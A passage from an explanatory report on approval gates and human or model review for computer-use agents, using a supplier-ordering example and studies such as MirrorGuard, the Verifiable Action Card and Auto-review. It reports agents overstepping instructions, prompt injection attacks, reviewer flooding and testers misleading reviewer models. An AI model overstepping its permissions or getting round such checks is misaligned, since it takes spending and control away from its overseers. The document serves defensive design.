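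In *MirrorGuard*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms on 39 harmless desktop tasks with six agents. GuardAgent, one of the defences tested, turns each screenshot into a text description, has a language model write code to check the proposed action against that text, and ends the task if the check fails. It wrongly stopped 22.2% of the harmless tasks. The researchers blame both the all-or-nothing response and the detail lost when a screenshot becomes text.

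MirrorGuard reads the agent's reasoning before the agent chooses an action and rewrites reasoning that looks unsafe. For example, it may insert a step to check what a file contains before deleting it. Its training data also included a "Stop & Ask" correction for operations that can't be reversed. On a benchmark of risky tasks, MirrorGuard cut the unsafe rate of one agent, ByteDance's UI-TARS, from 66.5% to 13.0%. It wrongly refused 5.1% of the harmless tasks.

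These results are encouraging for steering an agent away from harm, but they don't measure how often it asked for approval when it should have. An agent would count as safe whether it refused a dangerous task or asked the user first, so the depot can't treat the 13.0% as a rate of missed approvals.

### Writing fixed rules in the harness

The depot can also write its own rules, such as "hold every click on 'Place order'" or "hold any change to the address page". A fixed rule works the same way every time, so a technician can test it before the agent starts work. Text on the page can't change the rule, and the rule can include the depot's own limits. If a rule like the first had applied to Fowler's checkout page, the purchase would have waited for his approval, regardless of how Operator interpreted the step.

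Rules fail when the portal has a route their author didn't foresee. Pressing Enter in the last field might submit the form without a click, or a script might call the page's submit function directly. The supplier might rename the button, or add a "Buy again" link to the order history.

It is therefore safer to list what the agent may do without approval and hold everything else. OpenAI recommends an allowlist of actions as well as sites. For the weekly order, the agent may search, open a product page, set a quantity, choose a delivery date and add items to the basket. If the supplier renames a listed button, the harness holds a harmless click until the clerk approves it. With a list of forbidden actions, renaming "Place order" could let a real order through. An allowlist still depends on the harness identifying each control correctly, and it suits a repetitive task much better than open-ended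 research across many sites.

The methods work best together, with the harness holding an action if any of them flags it. Suppose the model fails to request approval in 6% of cases where it should, and the depot's rules miss 5%. If the misses were independent, both would fail in 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.3% of cases. The real rate would probably be higher, since an unusual page can cause both to fail. False alarms also add up, and a clerk who sees too many may stop reading them. For purchases, the fixed rule should come first, and neither the model nor the classifier should be able to cancel it. The model's judgement is most useful in unexpected situations that no rule covers.

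### Six actions on the supplier portal

The table applies the six questions to the depot's portal, assuming the clerk has asked the agent to order 40 filters.

| Action | Main effect | What the depot should require |
|---|---|---|
| Read a price | Almost none | No approval |
| Put 40 filters in the basket | The clerk can empty it | No approval, if the basket doesn't reserve stock |
| Upload a purchase order | A document leaves the depot for good | Pre-approval naming the file and the supplier |
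| Send the supplier a message | It speaks for the depot | Approval of the final text |
| Place the order | It commits money | Approval of the completed order |
| Change the depot's bank details | Money may go to the wrong account | Hand-off to an authorised person |

Messages should wait for approval even when they look routine. For example, a supplier may treat "Can you deliver on Friday instead?" as a change to the order. If the depot's agent sends the same question every week, the depot could approve a fixed text once and let the agent fill in only the date. Any other wording would still need approval.

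The recommendation for bank details is stricter than OpenAI's list, which doesn't include them. The closest entries would let the agent make the change after a confirmation. But a wrong or fraudulent account number may go unnoticed until a refund fails to arrive, and by then the money may be gone. Attackers are also likely to target these changes with prompt injection, since they can profit from them directly. A depot changes its bank details perhaps once in several years, so having a person type them adds little work. It also keeps the numbers out of the agent's screenshots, provided the harness stops capturing the screen during the hand-off.

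An action's classification can change with the account's permissions and the size of the order. If the agent's login can only save drafts, pressing "Save order" is in the same class as filling the basket. If the order is for 400 filters, the depot may want a manager to approve it instead of the clerk. If the supplier adds a feature that isn't in the table, such as a monthly subscription for filters, the harness should hold any action that uses it until someone at the depot has classified it.

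## How does an approval gate work, step by step?

An approval gate has to ensure that the supplier receives the order the reviewer approved. The harness therefore has to determine what the held click would do, show this to the reviewer, and check just before clicking that nothing has changed.

### One order through the gate

Suppose HF-2207 costs $25, so Monday's order for 40 filters comes to $1,000. The depot has already decided that "Place order" needs approval. The order then passes through nine steps:

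1. The agent signs in, finds the filter and fills in the form without interruption.
2. The agent requests a click on "Place order". The harness withholds the click and carries out no other requests while it waits, so the agent can't change the form that the reviewer is reading.
3. The harness reads the item, quantity, price, total, address and delivery date from the form.
4. It shows these values to the reviewer in a window that the portal can't alter.
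5. The reviewer approves, and the harness saves the decision with the approved values.
6. Just before clicking, the harness reads the form again and compares it with the saved values.
7. If they match, the harness marks the approval as used and clicks once.
8. The harness opens the order history and compares the new order with the approved values.
9. It adds the order number and the result of this comparison to the log, which already has an entry for each earlier step.

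The harness should read the values from the form because the agent's summary may not match what the agent typed. An agent that typed 400 by accident will probably still describe the order as 40 filters, since that is what the clerk asked for.

On a web page, the harness can read the fields through the browser. An old desktop program may not expose its fields. In that case, the harness can show the reviewer a screenshot of the form and use text recognition for the later comparison, but this is less reliable.

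After the reviewer approves, the harness might save a record like this:

```json
{
  "approval": "A-1017",
  "action": "click Place order in the portal",
  "item": "HF-2207",
  "quantity": 40,
  "unit_price": 25.00,
  "total": 1000.00,
  "currency": "USD",
  "delivery_date": "2026-10-16",
  "approved_by": "purchasing clerk",
  "valid_until": "2026-10-12T10:15",
  "used": false
}
```

The record belongs outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit it.

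Now suppose a colleague who shares the login changes the quantity to 400 just after the reviewer approves. The button has the same label and the same position as before, but the form is different:

| Field | Approved | On the form now |
|---|---|---|
| Item | HF-2207 | HF-2207 |
| Quantity | 40 | 400 |
| Unit price | $25 | $25 |
| Total | $1,000 | $10,000 |

The harness must block the click, cancel the approval and show the reviewer what changed. It shouldn't reset the quantity to 40 and continue, because the colleague may need more filters. The order needs a new approval whichever quantity is right.

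The comparison should cover only the fields that matter to the depot. If it covered the whole page, a changing clock or stock counter would cancel every approval. It should also compare amounts as numbers, because a harness that only removed the punctuation would turn both $10.00 and $1,000 into "1000".

It is also safer for the harness to mark the approval as used before it clicks. If it then crashes, the depot may have no order, but a clerk can fix that. If it clicked first and crashed before marking the approval, it could find the approval unused when it restarted and place a second order.

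### Refusals, delays and unclear results

If the reviewer declines, the harness doesn't click. OpenAI advises developers to tell the model what ran and what didn't before asking it to continue. At the depot, the message might be: "The form is complete. The reviewer declined the order, so the harness did not submit it." Without this message, the model may continue as if the order had gone through, or repeat the same click request.

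The harness should reject repeat requests for a declined order unless the values have changed. Otherwise an agent stuck in a loop could keep resubmitting the order until a tired reviewer approves it. The depot should also empty the basket, since a colleague might otherwise submit it.

A reviewer who doesn't answer hasn't approved anything, so the harness should cancel the request when the waiting time runs out. The depot can set that time to suit the supplier's deadline. If orders for Friday close at noon, a request that times out at 11:30 leaves half an hour to reach somebody else. If the portal signs the agent out during the wait, the agent has to fill in the form again and the reviewer has to approve the new one.

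An approval can also expire. In the protocol by Zhu and Wang, each permission has a start and an end time, and the system checks the time again just before it acts, so an approval that was valid when the reviewer gave it can still fail. The time limit is useful even if the form hasn't changed, because the comparison covers only the form, and somebody at the depot may have bought the filters by phone in the meantime.

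The hardest case is an unclear result, such as when the harness clicks, the portal shows a spinning wheel, and no confirmation appears. Zhu and Wang treat this as a separate outcome, "Indeterminate". Their protocol also gives every approval for the same request the same idempotency key, so once one approval has led to an order, the system refuses the others.

The depot's harness can follow the same principle by blocking any new approval for Monday's filters until it is clear what happened. It should check the order history first. If the order isn't there after a few minutes, a clerk should phone the supplier before anyone tries again.

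### Why the harness has to enforce the gate

An instruction to the model, such as "always ask before placing an order", can't block a click that the model requests without asking. OpenAI therefore treats such instructions as a supplement to controls in the application and its environment.

Even a model that always asked for approval couldn't run the gate alone. After the reviewer answers, the model has only the last screenshot it received, so it may request the click without detecting that a value in the form has changed from 40 to 400. The harness can read the form when it clicks.

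The reviewer's answer must also bypass the model, for example through a button that sends it directly to the harness, so that nothing the model reads can substitute for it. If the model has to interpret the answer from a message, text on the page that imitates an approval might have the same effect as a real one.

It is easy to build only part of an approval gate. Google's guide tells developers to wait for the user when an action needs confirmation, but its example loop carries out each requested action without checking the safety decision. A developer who copied only the loop would have no working gate. The guide also shows how to give the model a `yield_to_user` function for requesting help when an action seems unsafe or ambiguous, but this works only if the model calls it.

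### What OpenAI's samples recheck

OpenAI's parcel-pickup sample checks the position of a click when the model requests it and again just before the harness carries it out. If the control has moved in between, the harness raises an error instead of clicking.

This sample has no human reviewer, so the two checks run only a moment apart. With a reviewer, several minutes may pass between them, which makes the second check more important.

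The sample checks only the type of action and its position. If the depot copied it, a click on "Place order" would pass whether the form contained 40 or 400. Another OpenAI sample, which creates a visitor badge, does check a value, letting the model type only the name "Mira". But it doesn't read the field again before the final click, so it would detect a later change only when it checked the finished badge. That is soon enough for a badge, but by then a $10,000 order would already have been placed.

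Reading the form immediately before the click still leaves a small gap, because a web page can run code during submission that changes a value the harness has already checked. To close this gap, the harness has to inspect the data as it leaves the browser.

### The Verifiable Action Card

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) describe a gate that does this for browser agents. They also address a weakness in ordinary approval requests, where text from a web page or a misled model can make a harmful action look harmless to the reviewer.

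Their gate has five components:

- Provenance fencing labels everything that comes from the web page as untrusted data, so that the model and the gate can distinguish it from the user's instruction.
- The action descriptor records what the click would do. Trusted code reads the destination, recipient, amount and any attached file from the form, and ignores the model's description.
- The card displays these details in the browser's own interface, where the page can't change them. "Deny" is the default choice.
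- Risk gating uses the form's structure to decide whether a click commits the user to something. It marks the action as high-risk if the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or if the user asked only for information.
- Execution binding compares the outgoing request with the approved details and stops it if they differ.

None of this needs an extra call to the model, so apart from the reviewer's time it adds almost no delay.

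The researchers built the gate into a working browser and tested it on 24 scenarios, of which 13 were attacks and 11 were legitimate tasks. The pages ran on a local server, which recorded what each agent actually submitted. These are the combined results for five models over 293 trials:

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 78% | 80% |
| Confirmation based on the button's label | 72% | 77% |
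| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |
| The card without provenance fencing | 0% | 77% |

The card reduced task completion only slightly. Agents failed about a fifth of the legitimate tasks even without a gate, and the card never wrongly blocked one. Provenance fencing did not change how often attacks succeeded, so the other components account for the result.

Without a gate, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time across models according to the paper's abstract and results, but 80% to 100% according to its introduction. The per-model results support the wider range, because attacks succeeded 68% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 100% comes from a model with only seven trials in all. The paper also gives the number of scenarios as ten in one passage and 24 elsewhere, and three of the five models attempted only some of them.

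A more serious limitation is that a simple program, rather than a person, reviewed the actions. When given only the button's label, it refused the action if the label contained one of five alarming words, such as "transfer" or "delete", that the user hadn't used. When given the card, it refused every action marked high-risk and approved the rest.

The 0% therefore means the gate flagged or stopped every attack in the test. A gate that automatically blocked flagged actions would have scored the same without a reviewer. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how many attacks real people would catch, and propose a study to find out.

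The depot would also have to adapt the design to orders. The published algorithm stores only one amount per form. It reads fields with names such as "price", "total" or "qty", and each value replaces the previous one. If the unit price were read last, a change from 40 filters to 400 would leave the stored amount at $25, and the final comparison would miss the change. If the total were read last, the gate would mark the order as high-risk every week, because the clerk's instruction gives a quantity but no total.

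The final comparison also leaves out the item number, which matters to the depot. According to one passage, the comparison covers the recipient and the amount, and another passage adds the type of action and the destination. HF-2270 could therefore replace HF-2207 if the two cost the same.

The gate recognises a commitment mainly by the form that the button belongs to. Under the published rules, it could miss an ordinary button that sends the order through the page's own code instead of a form. The depot's technician can find out which method the portal uses by recording one order in a test account.

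### Batches and scripts

When one reply contains several actions, OpenAI's rule is to stop before the first one that needs confirmation. Suppose the model's reply is to type 40, click "Place order" and then close the confirmation message. The harness would type the 40 and hold the click for review. It is safest to discard the last action, because the model generated it before the result of the order was available. After the reviewer decides, the harness can send the model a new screenshot and let it continue.

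One approval may cover several actions if the reviewer can see all of them. OpenAI accepts a single confirmation for a group of clearly defined risky actions that are about to happen, but not for unclear later steps. The clerk could approve three orders, for $1,000, $240 and $90, on one screen that lists each order and the $1,330 total. The harness should still save three separate approvals and check each order before the agent clicks to place it. Otherwise a changed second order could go through because the first was approved.

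Scripts are harder, because the reviewer may not be able to tell what the code will do. Take this one:

```python
for line in order_lines:
    fill_form(line)
    page.click("text=Place order")
```

If the list has fifteen lines, approving this script once places fifteen orders. The number of lines isn't in the code and may change before the script runs. A clerk who buys filters also can't be expected to read Python. OpenAI's sample, which shows each script to a person before running it, therefore gives the depot less protection than it seems to.

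A better method is to put the gate inside the function that places an order. The script calls `place_order(line)`, and the function pauses for approval each time. The reviewer then sees fifteen orders with their quantities and totals instead of three lines of code. The harness's time limit for the script has to allow for these pauses, because a limit of 30 seconds, as in OpenAI's sample, will often run out before the reviewer has answered.

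This works only if the script has no other way to press the button. In the JavaScript set-up OpenAI describes, scripts receive Playwright's `page` object, which controls the whole browser tab, so a script can click "Place order" without calling `place_order`. To prevent this, the depot can withhold `page` and give scripts only a few functions of its own. If scripts need full control of the page, the gate has to be somewhere they can't reach, such as a proxy that holds every order request until the harness confirms an approval.

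### When another route reaches the same effect

The same problem arises whenever an agent can also place the order through an API or a command, because a gate on the portal's button doesn't cover those routes.

Zhu and Wang start by listing every route to each consequential effect. All the routes must pass through the same check, and the same rules apply to the order whichever route the agent chooses. An approval is a single-use ticket for one route and one state of the application. It records who is acting, the exact effect, the version of the record and what the agent has already done. Just before the effect happens, the system reads the current state and compares it with the ticket.

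A ticket for the portal doesn't work for the API, even if the two orders look the same, because the same values can mean different things on the two routes. Suppose the portal takes orders in single filters and the API takes them in boxes of ten. A quantity of 40 would then mean $1,000 of filters through the portal and $10,000 through the API. If the agent tries to use a portal ticket for the API, the system cancels the ticket and the agent has to start again with a new one.

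The ticket is tied to a version of the record, so it can also catch changes that a comparison of a few fields would miss. If a colleague edits the delivery notes, the record gets a new version number and the old ticket stops working. The drawback is that harmless edits cancel approvals too.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with 12 families of effects, such as deleting a document, sending a message or granting access. Each family had one route through each of five interfaces: the screen, the command line, an API, a script and an MCP server. They ran 1,732 scenarios across these 60 routes through two versions of the software, which produced 3,464 traces, or records of what happened. All the traces matched the expected outcome. In total, 960 actions went through, 2,312 did not, and 192 went through after the agent obtained a new ticket.

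They also removed parts of the protocol to see what each contributed. A check on the screen alone handled 576 of the 1,732 scenarios correctly. Applying the same rules to every interface raised this to 1,440. Of the remaining 292 failures, 96 were attempts to use an approval on a different route, 96 were changes made after approval, and 100 were cases in which the agent combined permitted steps into a forbidden action. For example, it could read a confidential document through one interface and send it to an outsider through another.

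The researchers tested a reference model using rules, scenarios and expected outcomes they wrote themselves. No AI model operated a real application, and the software received structured requests instead of clicks. The results show that the protocol follows its own rules, and the failure counts depend on how many scenarios of each type the researchers included. They have not released the code or the traces, so others can't repeat the test.

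The depot couldn't adopt the whole protocol, because the supplier's server would have to check the tickets. It can get much of the benefit by removing the agent's other ways to order. If the agent's API credential can only read prices and order history, and the sandbox blocks other connections, the agent can order only through the portal. The depot has to review these restrictions whenever it gives the agent a new tool. Zhu and Wang warn that their protocol gives no protection on a route that nobody has listed.

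### Review requests in Copilot Studio

The depot's reviewer may not be at a computer when the agent reaches "Place order", so Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, contacts the reviewer by email. Lazrek (2026) announced the general release of computer use on 13 May in *Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available*, but Microsoft's page on human supervision still described human supervision as a preview feature not meant for production use.

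When the agent needs confirmation or more information, it can send a review request by Outlook. The developer names reviewers in the tool's settings, but Microsoft notes that only the tool's maker receives the requests. In some configurations, they go instead to the person who first set up the connection, if the developer has named that person as a reviewer. If a contractor built the depot's agent, the contractor could receive a question about filters that only the clerk can answer.

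The email gives the agent's name, the tool, the agent's request and the deadline. It also has a text box for a "Yes", a "No" or the missing information, and a link to the agent's activity record. Microsoft's list of the main fields has no separate field for the pending values, such as a quantity or a total, so the reviewer should open the activity record before replying. The reviewer can also answer there if the organisation has turned that feature on.

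The run stays paused until somebody answers. If nobody does so by the deadline in the email, it stops.

The requests have broadened over time. In Microsoft's January 2026 documentation, the agent sent one when the model detected possible malicious instructions in a screenshot, and a reviewer decided whether the warning was genuine. Before that, such a detection had stopped the run immediately. By May, the agent could also ask for ordinary confirmations and missing information.

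But the model still controls when it sends a request. Microsoft warns that the model may fail to send one when it's needed, and that developers shouldn't rely on the feature as a "safety fail-safe". The model may also request information it shouldn't have, so Microsoft tells reviewers not to reply with passwords or card numbers. Replies may remain in the organisation's records, where other authorised users can read them.

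If the depot used Copilot Studio for its weekly order, it would need a separate control that the model can't skip. The simplest is a login that can only save drafts, so that the clerk submits each order.

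## Do people catch mistakes at the gate?

An approval gate helps only if the reviewer rejects wrong orders. To do that, the reviewer must see what the pending click will do, understand it, and have the time and a reason to reject it. Suppose the agent has put filter HF-2270 in the basket instead of HF-2207. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary can't catch the mistake, because the summary lists the right filter. A clerk who sees the actual item number may misread it, because only the last two digits are swapped. A clerk who notices the mistake at 11:58, when orders for Friday close at noon, may approve the order anyway and hope to fix it by phone.

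The harness can meet the first condition by reading the form itself. The other two depend on the person, but Irshad and colleagues tested their approval card with a program instead of a person. Other researchers have studied people supervising agents, with mostly discouraging results.

### What supervisors overlook

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a large technology firm to run three web tasks at once with Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that shows its plan, steps and screenshots. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, person and agent together got a pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, a list of recipes in five of ten, and a calculation of savings on aquarium passes in ten of twelve. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three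 items in the cart when there were only two.

The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on twelve people who had to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. Compared with the old display, people found errors faster and were more confident when they missed one, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. When people accepted wrong answers, they often said it was because the agent had approached the task reasonably. A clerk could make the same mistake by approving a form after watching the agent search, compare and fill it in sensibly, without checking the item number.

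Programmers show a similar pattern. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants worked with a programming agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. When they missed the defects, they were often highly confident, partly because they had run generic checks that couldn't reveal them.

In the largest study, *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate, with an agent that a hidden instruction had turned against them. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among participants who saw one warning at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", compared with 20.0% of those who saw a reminder beside every response and 25.0% of those who got a dialog that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious.

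Nobody in that study had to approve an action, so these aren't detection rates for a gate. The paper also gives conflicting sizes for the three groups, first about 100 each, then 183, 60 and 60. But the interrupting dialog appeared at the right moment, and three quarters of the people who were shown it still reported nothing odd. Li and colleagues blame "task-focused tunnelling", in which people concentrate so hard on finishing the job that they have no attention left for anything else. Technical experts did slightly worse than other users.

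Supervision helps in some cases. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages that steer visitors into choices against their interest, for instance through manipulative defaults. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these tricks when they supervised an agent. But they followed the agent's path so closely that they lost sight of the rest of the page, and the split screen divided their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions.

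### What a better prompt changes

A reviewer can see exactly what the agent is about to do and still miss the harm, because the harm may depend on earlier steps. For example, suppose the depot tells its agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy individual invoices into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name are correct, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

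Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the prompt matters in such cases. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, split them evenly among four versions of the prompt, and had everyone decide on 12 requests, half of them malicious. The first version described the action briefly, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth combined the same facts as the third into a statement of the consequence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

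| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helped further. The estimated result was 7.9 percentage points better than with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation ran through several steps, reviewers let through 7 of 30 requests with either version.

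Even with the best prompt and under favourable conditions, reviewers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. Half the requests were malicious, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious, and they had only twelve to decide on. A reviewer at work may see hundreds of requests, almost none of which should be refused.

### How often users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding tool. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published a few months earlier, reports 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is more informative, though they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather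 than because it is dangerous.

Anthropic also tested carelessness directly in an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the depot's clerk would. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than the same people as they grew tired. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts. Still, the gap between 13.6% and careful reading is too large for these limitations to explain fully.

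Many users go further and switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links this habit to actual damage. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported incidents it analyses. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files (some involved both). Incident reports leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is.

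### One refusal in 103

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a reviewer rarely has anything to refuse. It describes Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in which a second agent approves or refuses requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. Auto-review refused seven of the 720, or about one in 103.

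A person looking for those seven would need 6.6 hours to read all 720 requests at 33 seconds each, the median time with the best prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Suppose the seven were dangerous, the other 713 were harmless, and the person's error rates were the same as in that study. The person would refuse about five of the dangerous requests and about 101 of the harmless ones. Only one refusal in twenty would be justified, and the rest would delay somebody's work unnecessarily. Most people would refuse less often after a few days of this.

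Psychologists distinguish two processes that make reviewers more likely to miss mistakes. One is habituation to the prompt itself. Hossain and colleagues cite older research on consent dialogs, which found that people accept a dialog by habit if it resembles ones they have seen many times. The other is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. A reviewer who has approved a hundred correct requests has learned to click through the prompt and has also learned that the agent is usually right.

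The depot's clerk sees one prompt a week, so fatigue from a long session isn't a problem, but automation bias still is. If one order in 103 were wrong, the clerk would see a wrong one about every two years, after about a hundred Mondays when reading the form made no difference.

### Letting a model review the actions

In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer model in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The model's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that it had allowed.

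Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review interrupts users about 200 times less often than manual approval. When it refuses an action, it returns a reason, and the coding agent can look for a safer way to continue. The agent found another way after four of the seven refusals in the snapshot and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox. This figure measures convenience rather than safety, because a model that approved everything would score 100%. To measure safety, OpenAI wrote artificial test cases. Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went beyond its instructions, for example by weakening security settings, and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The prompt injection figure covers only three kinds of attack, and it fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included other kinds, such as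 destructive deletions. OpenAI considers most of the additional misses not serious.

These are a developer's own results for coding agents, and OpenAI says the method guarantees nothing. In OpenAI's attack exercises, testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have stopped. Auto-review also does not check what the agent does inside the sandbox. If the depot's sandbox allowed access to the supplier's portal, a reviewer model that worked only at the boundary would not check the order.

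Artificial cases may be easier than real ones. Anthropic tested its reviewer model on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, and the model missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic therefore considers the reviewer model an improvement for people who had switched off approval prompts, but arguably worse for people who read each prompt carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

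Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products, using 720 prompt injection attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with no reviewer, so the gap reflects the models doing the work more than the models reviewing it. With Auto-review off, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that Auto-review stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

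A reviewer model for the portal would also need the depot to give it the values that the harness reads from the form. Anthropic's reviewer model receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not the results of those actions, so that hostile text on a page can't influence it. In a portal, that input would include the agent's request to type "400" but wouldn't show that a click had landed on HF-2270.

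Even an accurate reviewer model also cannot replace human approval, because when it lets an order through, nobody with authority to spend the depot's money has agreed to it. The depot can use one to screen the many small actions that no clerk will read, or to warn the clerk about an unusual order, but the clerk still has to approve the purchase.

### More prompts or fewer?

More approval prompts let a person stop more actions, since a reviewer can stop only those the harness holds for approval, but people may read each prompt less carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) favors fewer prompts, arguing that the reviewer's attention is limited and that too many requests can make a system less safe. It also warns of flooding, in which an attacker makes the agent send so many requests that the reviewer stops reading them.

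The best experiment on this question does not clearly favor either side. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model had already let eight harmless actions through. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

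| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Model filters first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

The first two groups both saw prompts for all seven excess actions, so the comparison tests whether removing harmless prompts makes people more careful with the rest. People in the second group spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8, but they didn't block more actions. They may have taken longer only because the remaining prompts were harder.

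The group that set its own rules did worst, mainly because its members chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Approving one wasn't always a mistake, since someone may want a lounge pass they hadn't requested. Despite the group's result, its members felt as much in control as people in the other groups.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's. Cutting 18 prompts to 10 is a small change, and seven of those 10 should have been refused, so nobody had time to get used to approving. Cutting prompts probably helps when people would otherwise see dozens or hundreds.

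Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of when fewer prompts are better. Suppose a reviewer who sees every action refuses 5% of the dangerous ones, and a reviewer who sees only a selection refuses 17%. If the selection contains a share *c* of all dangerous actions, the second reviewer stops 0.17 × *c* of them. That is more than 5% whenever

*c* > 0.05 / 0.17 ≈ 29%.

A rule that selects which actions need approval can miss most of the dangerous ones and still do better than asking about everything. For the depot, a rule that holds every purchase for approval easily passes this test for wrong orders. But a reviewer who stops 17% of dangerous actions isn't much protection, so cutting prompts isn't enough on its own. Seip and colleagues cite confirmation fatigue as a reason to design agents that don't need to ask so often.

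### Remedies and the evidence for them

Showing the clerk all the relevant facts is the depot's easiest improvement and the one with the best experimental support. The prompt should put the clerk's instruction directly above the values on the form, with "40 × HF-2207" above "40 × HF-2270".

Grouping related actions into one approval has some indirect support. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions when people worked from a plan, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once they could see it. Approving a plan can prevent some mistakes, but it doesn't replace the approval before the last click. None of these experiments tested a single approval for several purchases. If the clerk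 approves fifteen order lines on one screen, a wrong line may be easier to overlook, so the harness should mark any line that differs from the previous order.

Users don't seem to like being asked only once, at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes this as the usual practice: the agent works alone and the user inspects the finished result. The paper presents a way to place checks during the task, which its 48 participants preferred, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). This preference doesn't show that people catch more mistakes. One prompt just before submission is enough for a task of a few minutes. In a two-hour task, an early check could reveal that the agent had chosen the wrong supplier before it based the rest of its work on that choice.

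Requiring more effort to approve riskier actions is plausible but less well tested. Li and colleagues conclude from their study of three kinds of warning that a warning should interrupt people and make checking easy. The depot could let the clerk approve a normal order with one click, but require the clerk to type the quantity when it is more than twice the usual amount. The clerk is more likely to notice a wrong quantity when typing "400" than when pressing "Approve". This would catch unusual quantities but not an item number that resembles the right one, so the clerk could also type the last four digits of the item number.

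Checking a sample afterwards takes little time, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) lists review after the fact as one of four kinds of oversight developers already use. But it can't undo an order that has already been placed, and it easily misses rare mistakes. If somebody checked a random tenth of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot, they would have about a 52% chance (1 − 0.9^7) of finding at least one of the seven refused actions. The depot places one order a week and doesn't need to sample, because its outcome check already covers every order.

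Sampling is more useful for checking the reviewer. The depot could copy Anthropic's method and, a few times a year, show the clerk a request for 400 filters that the harness will not carry out whatever the clerk decides. If the clerk approves it, the depot learns that its gate isn't working without ordering the filters. It should tell the clerk about these tests in advance, which is fairer and gives the clerk a reason to keep reading after a long run of correct orders.

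## Can the agent's design reduce the need for approvals?

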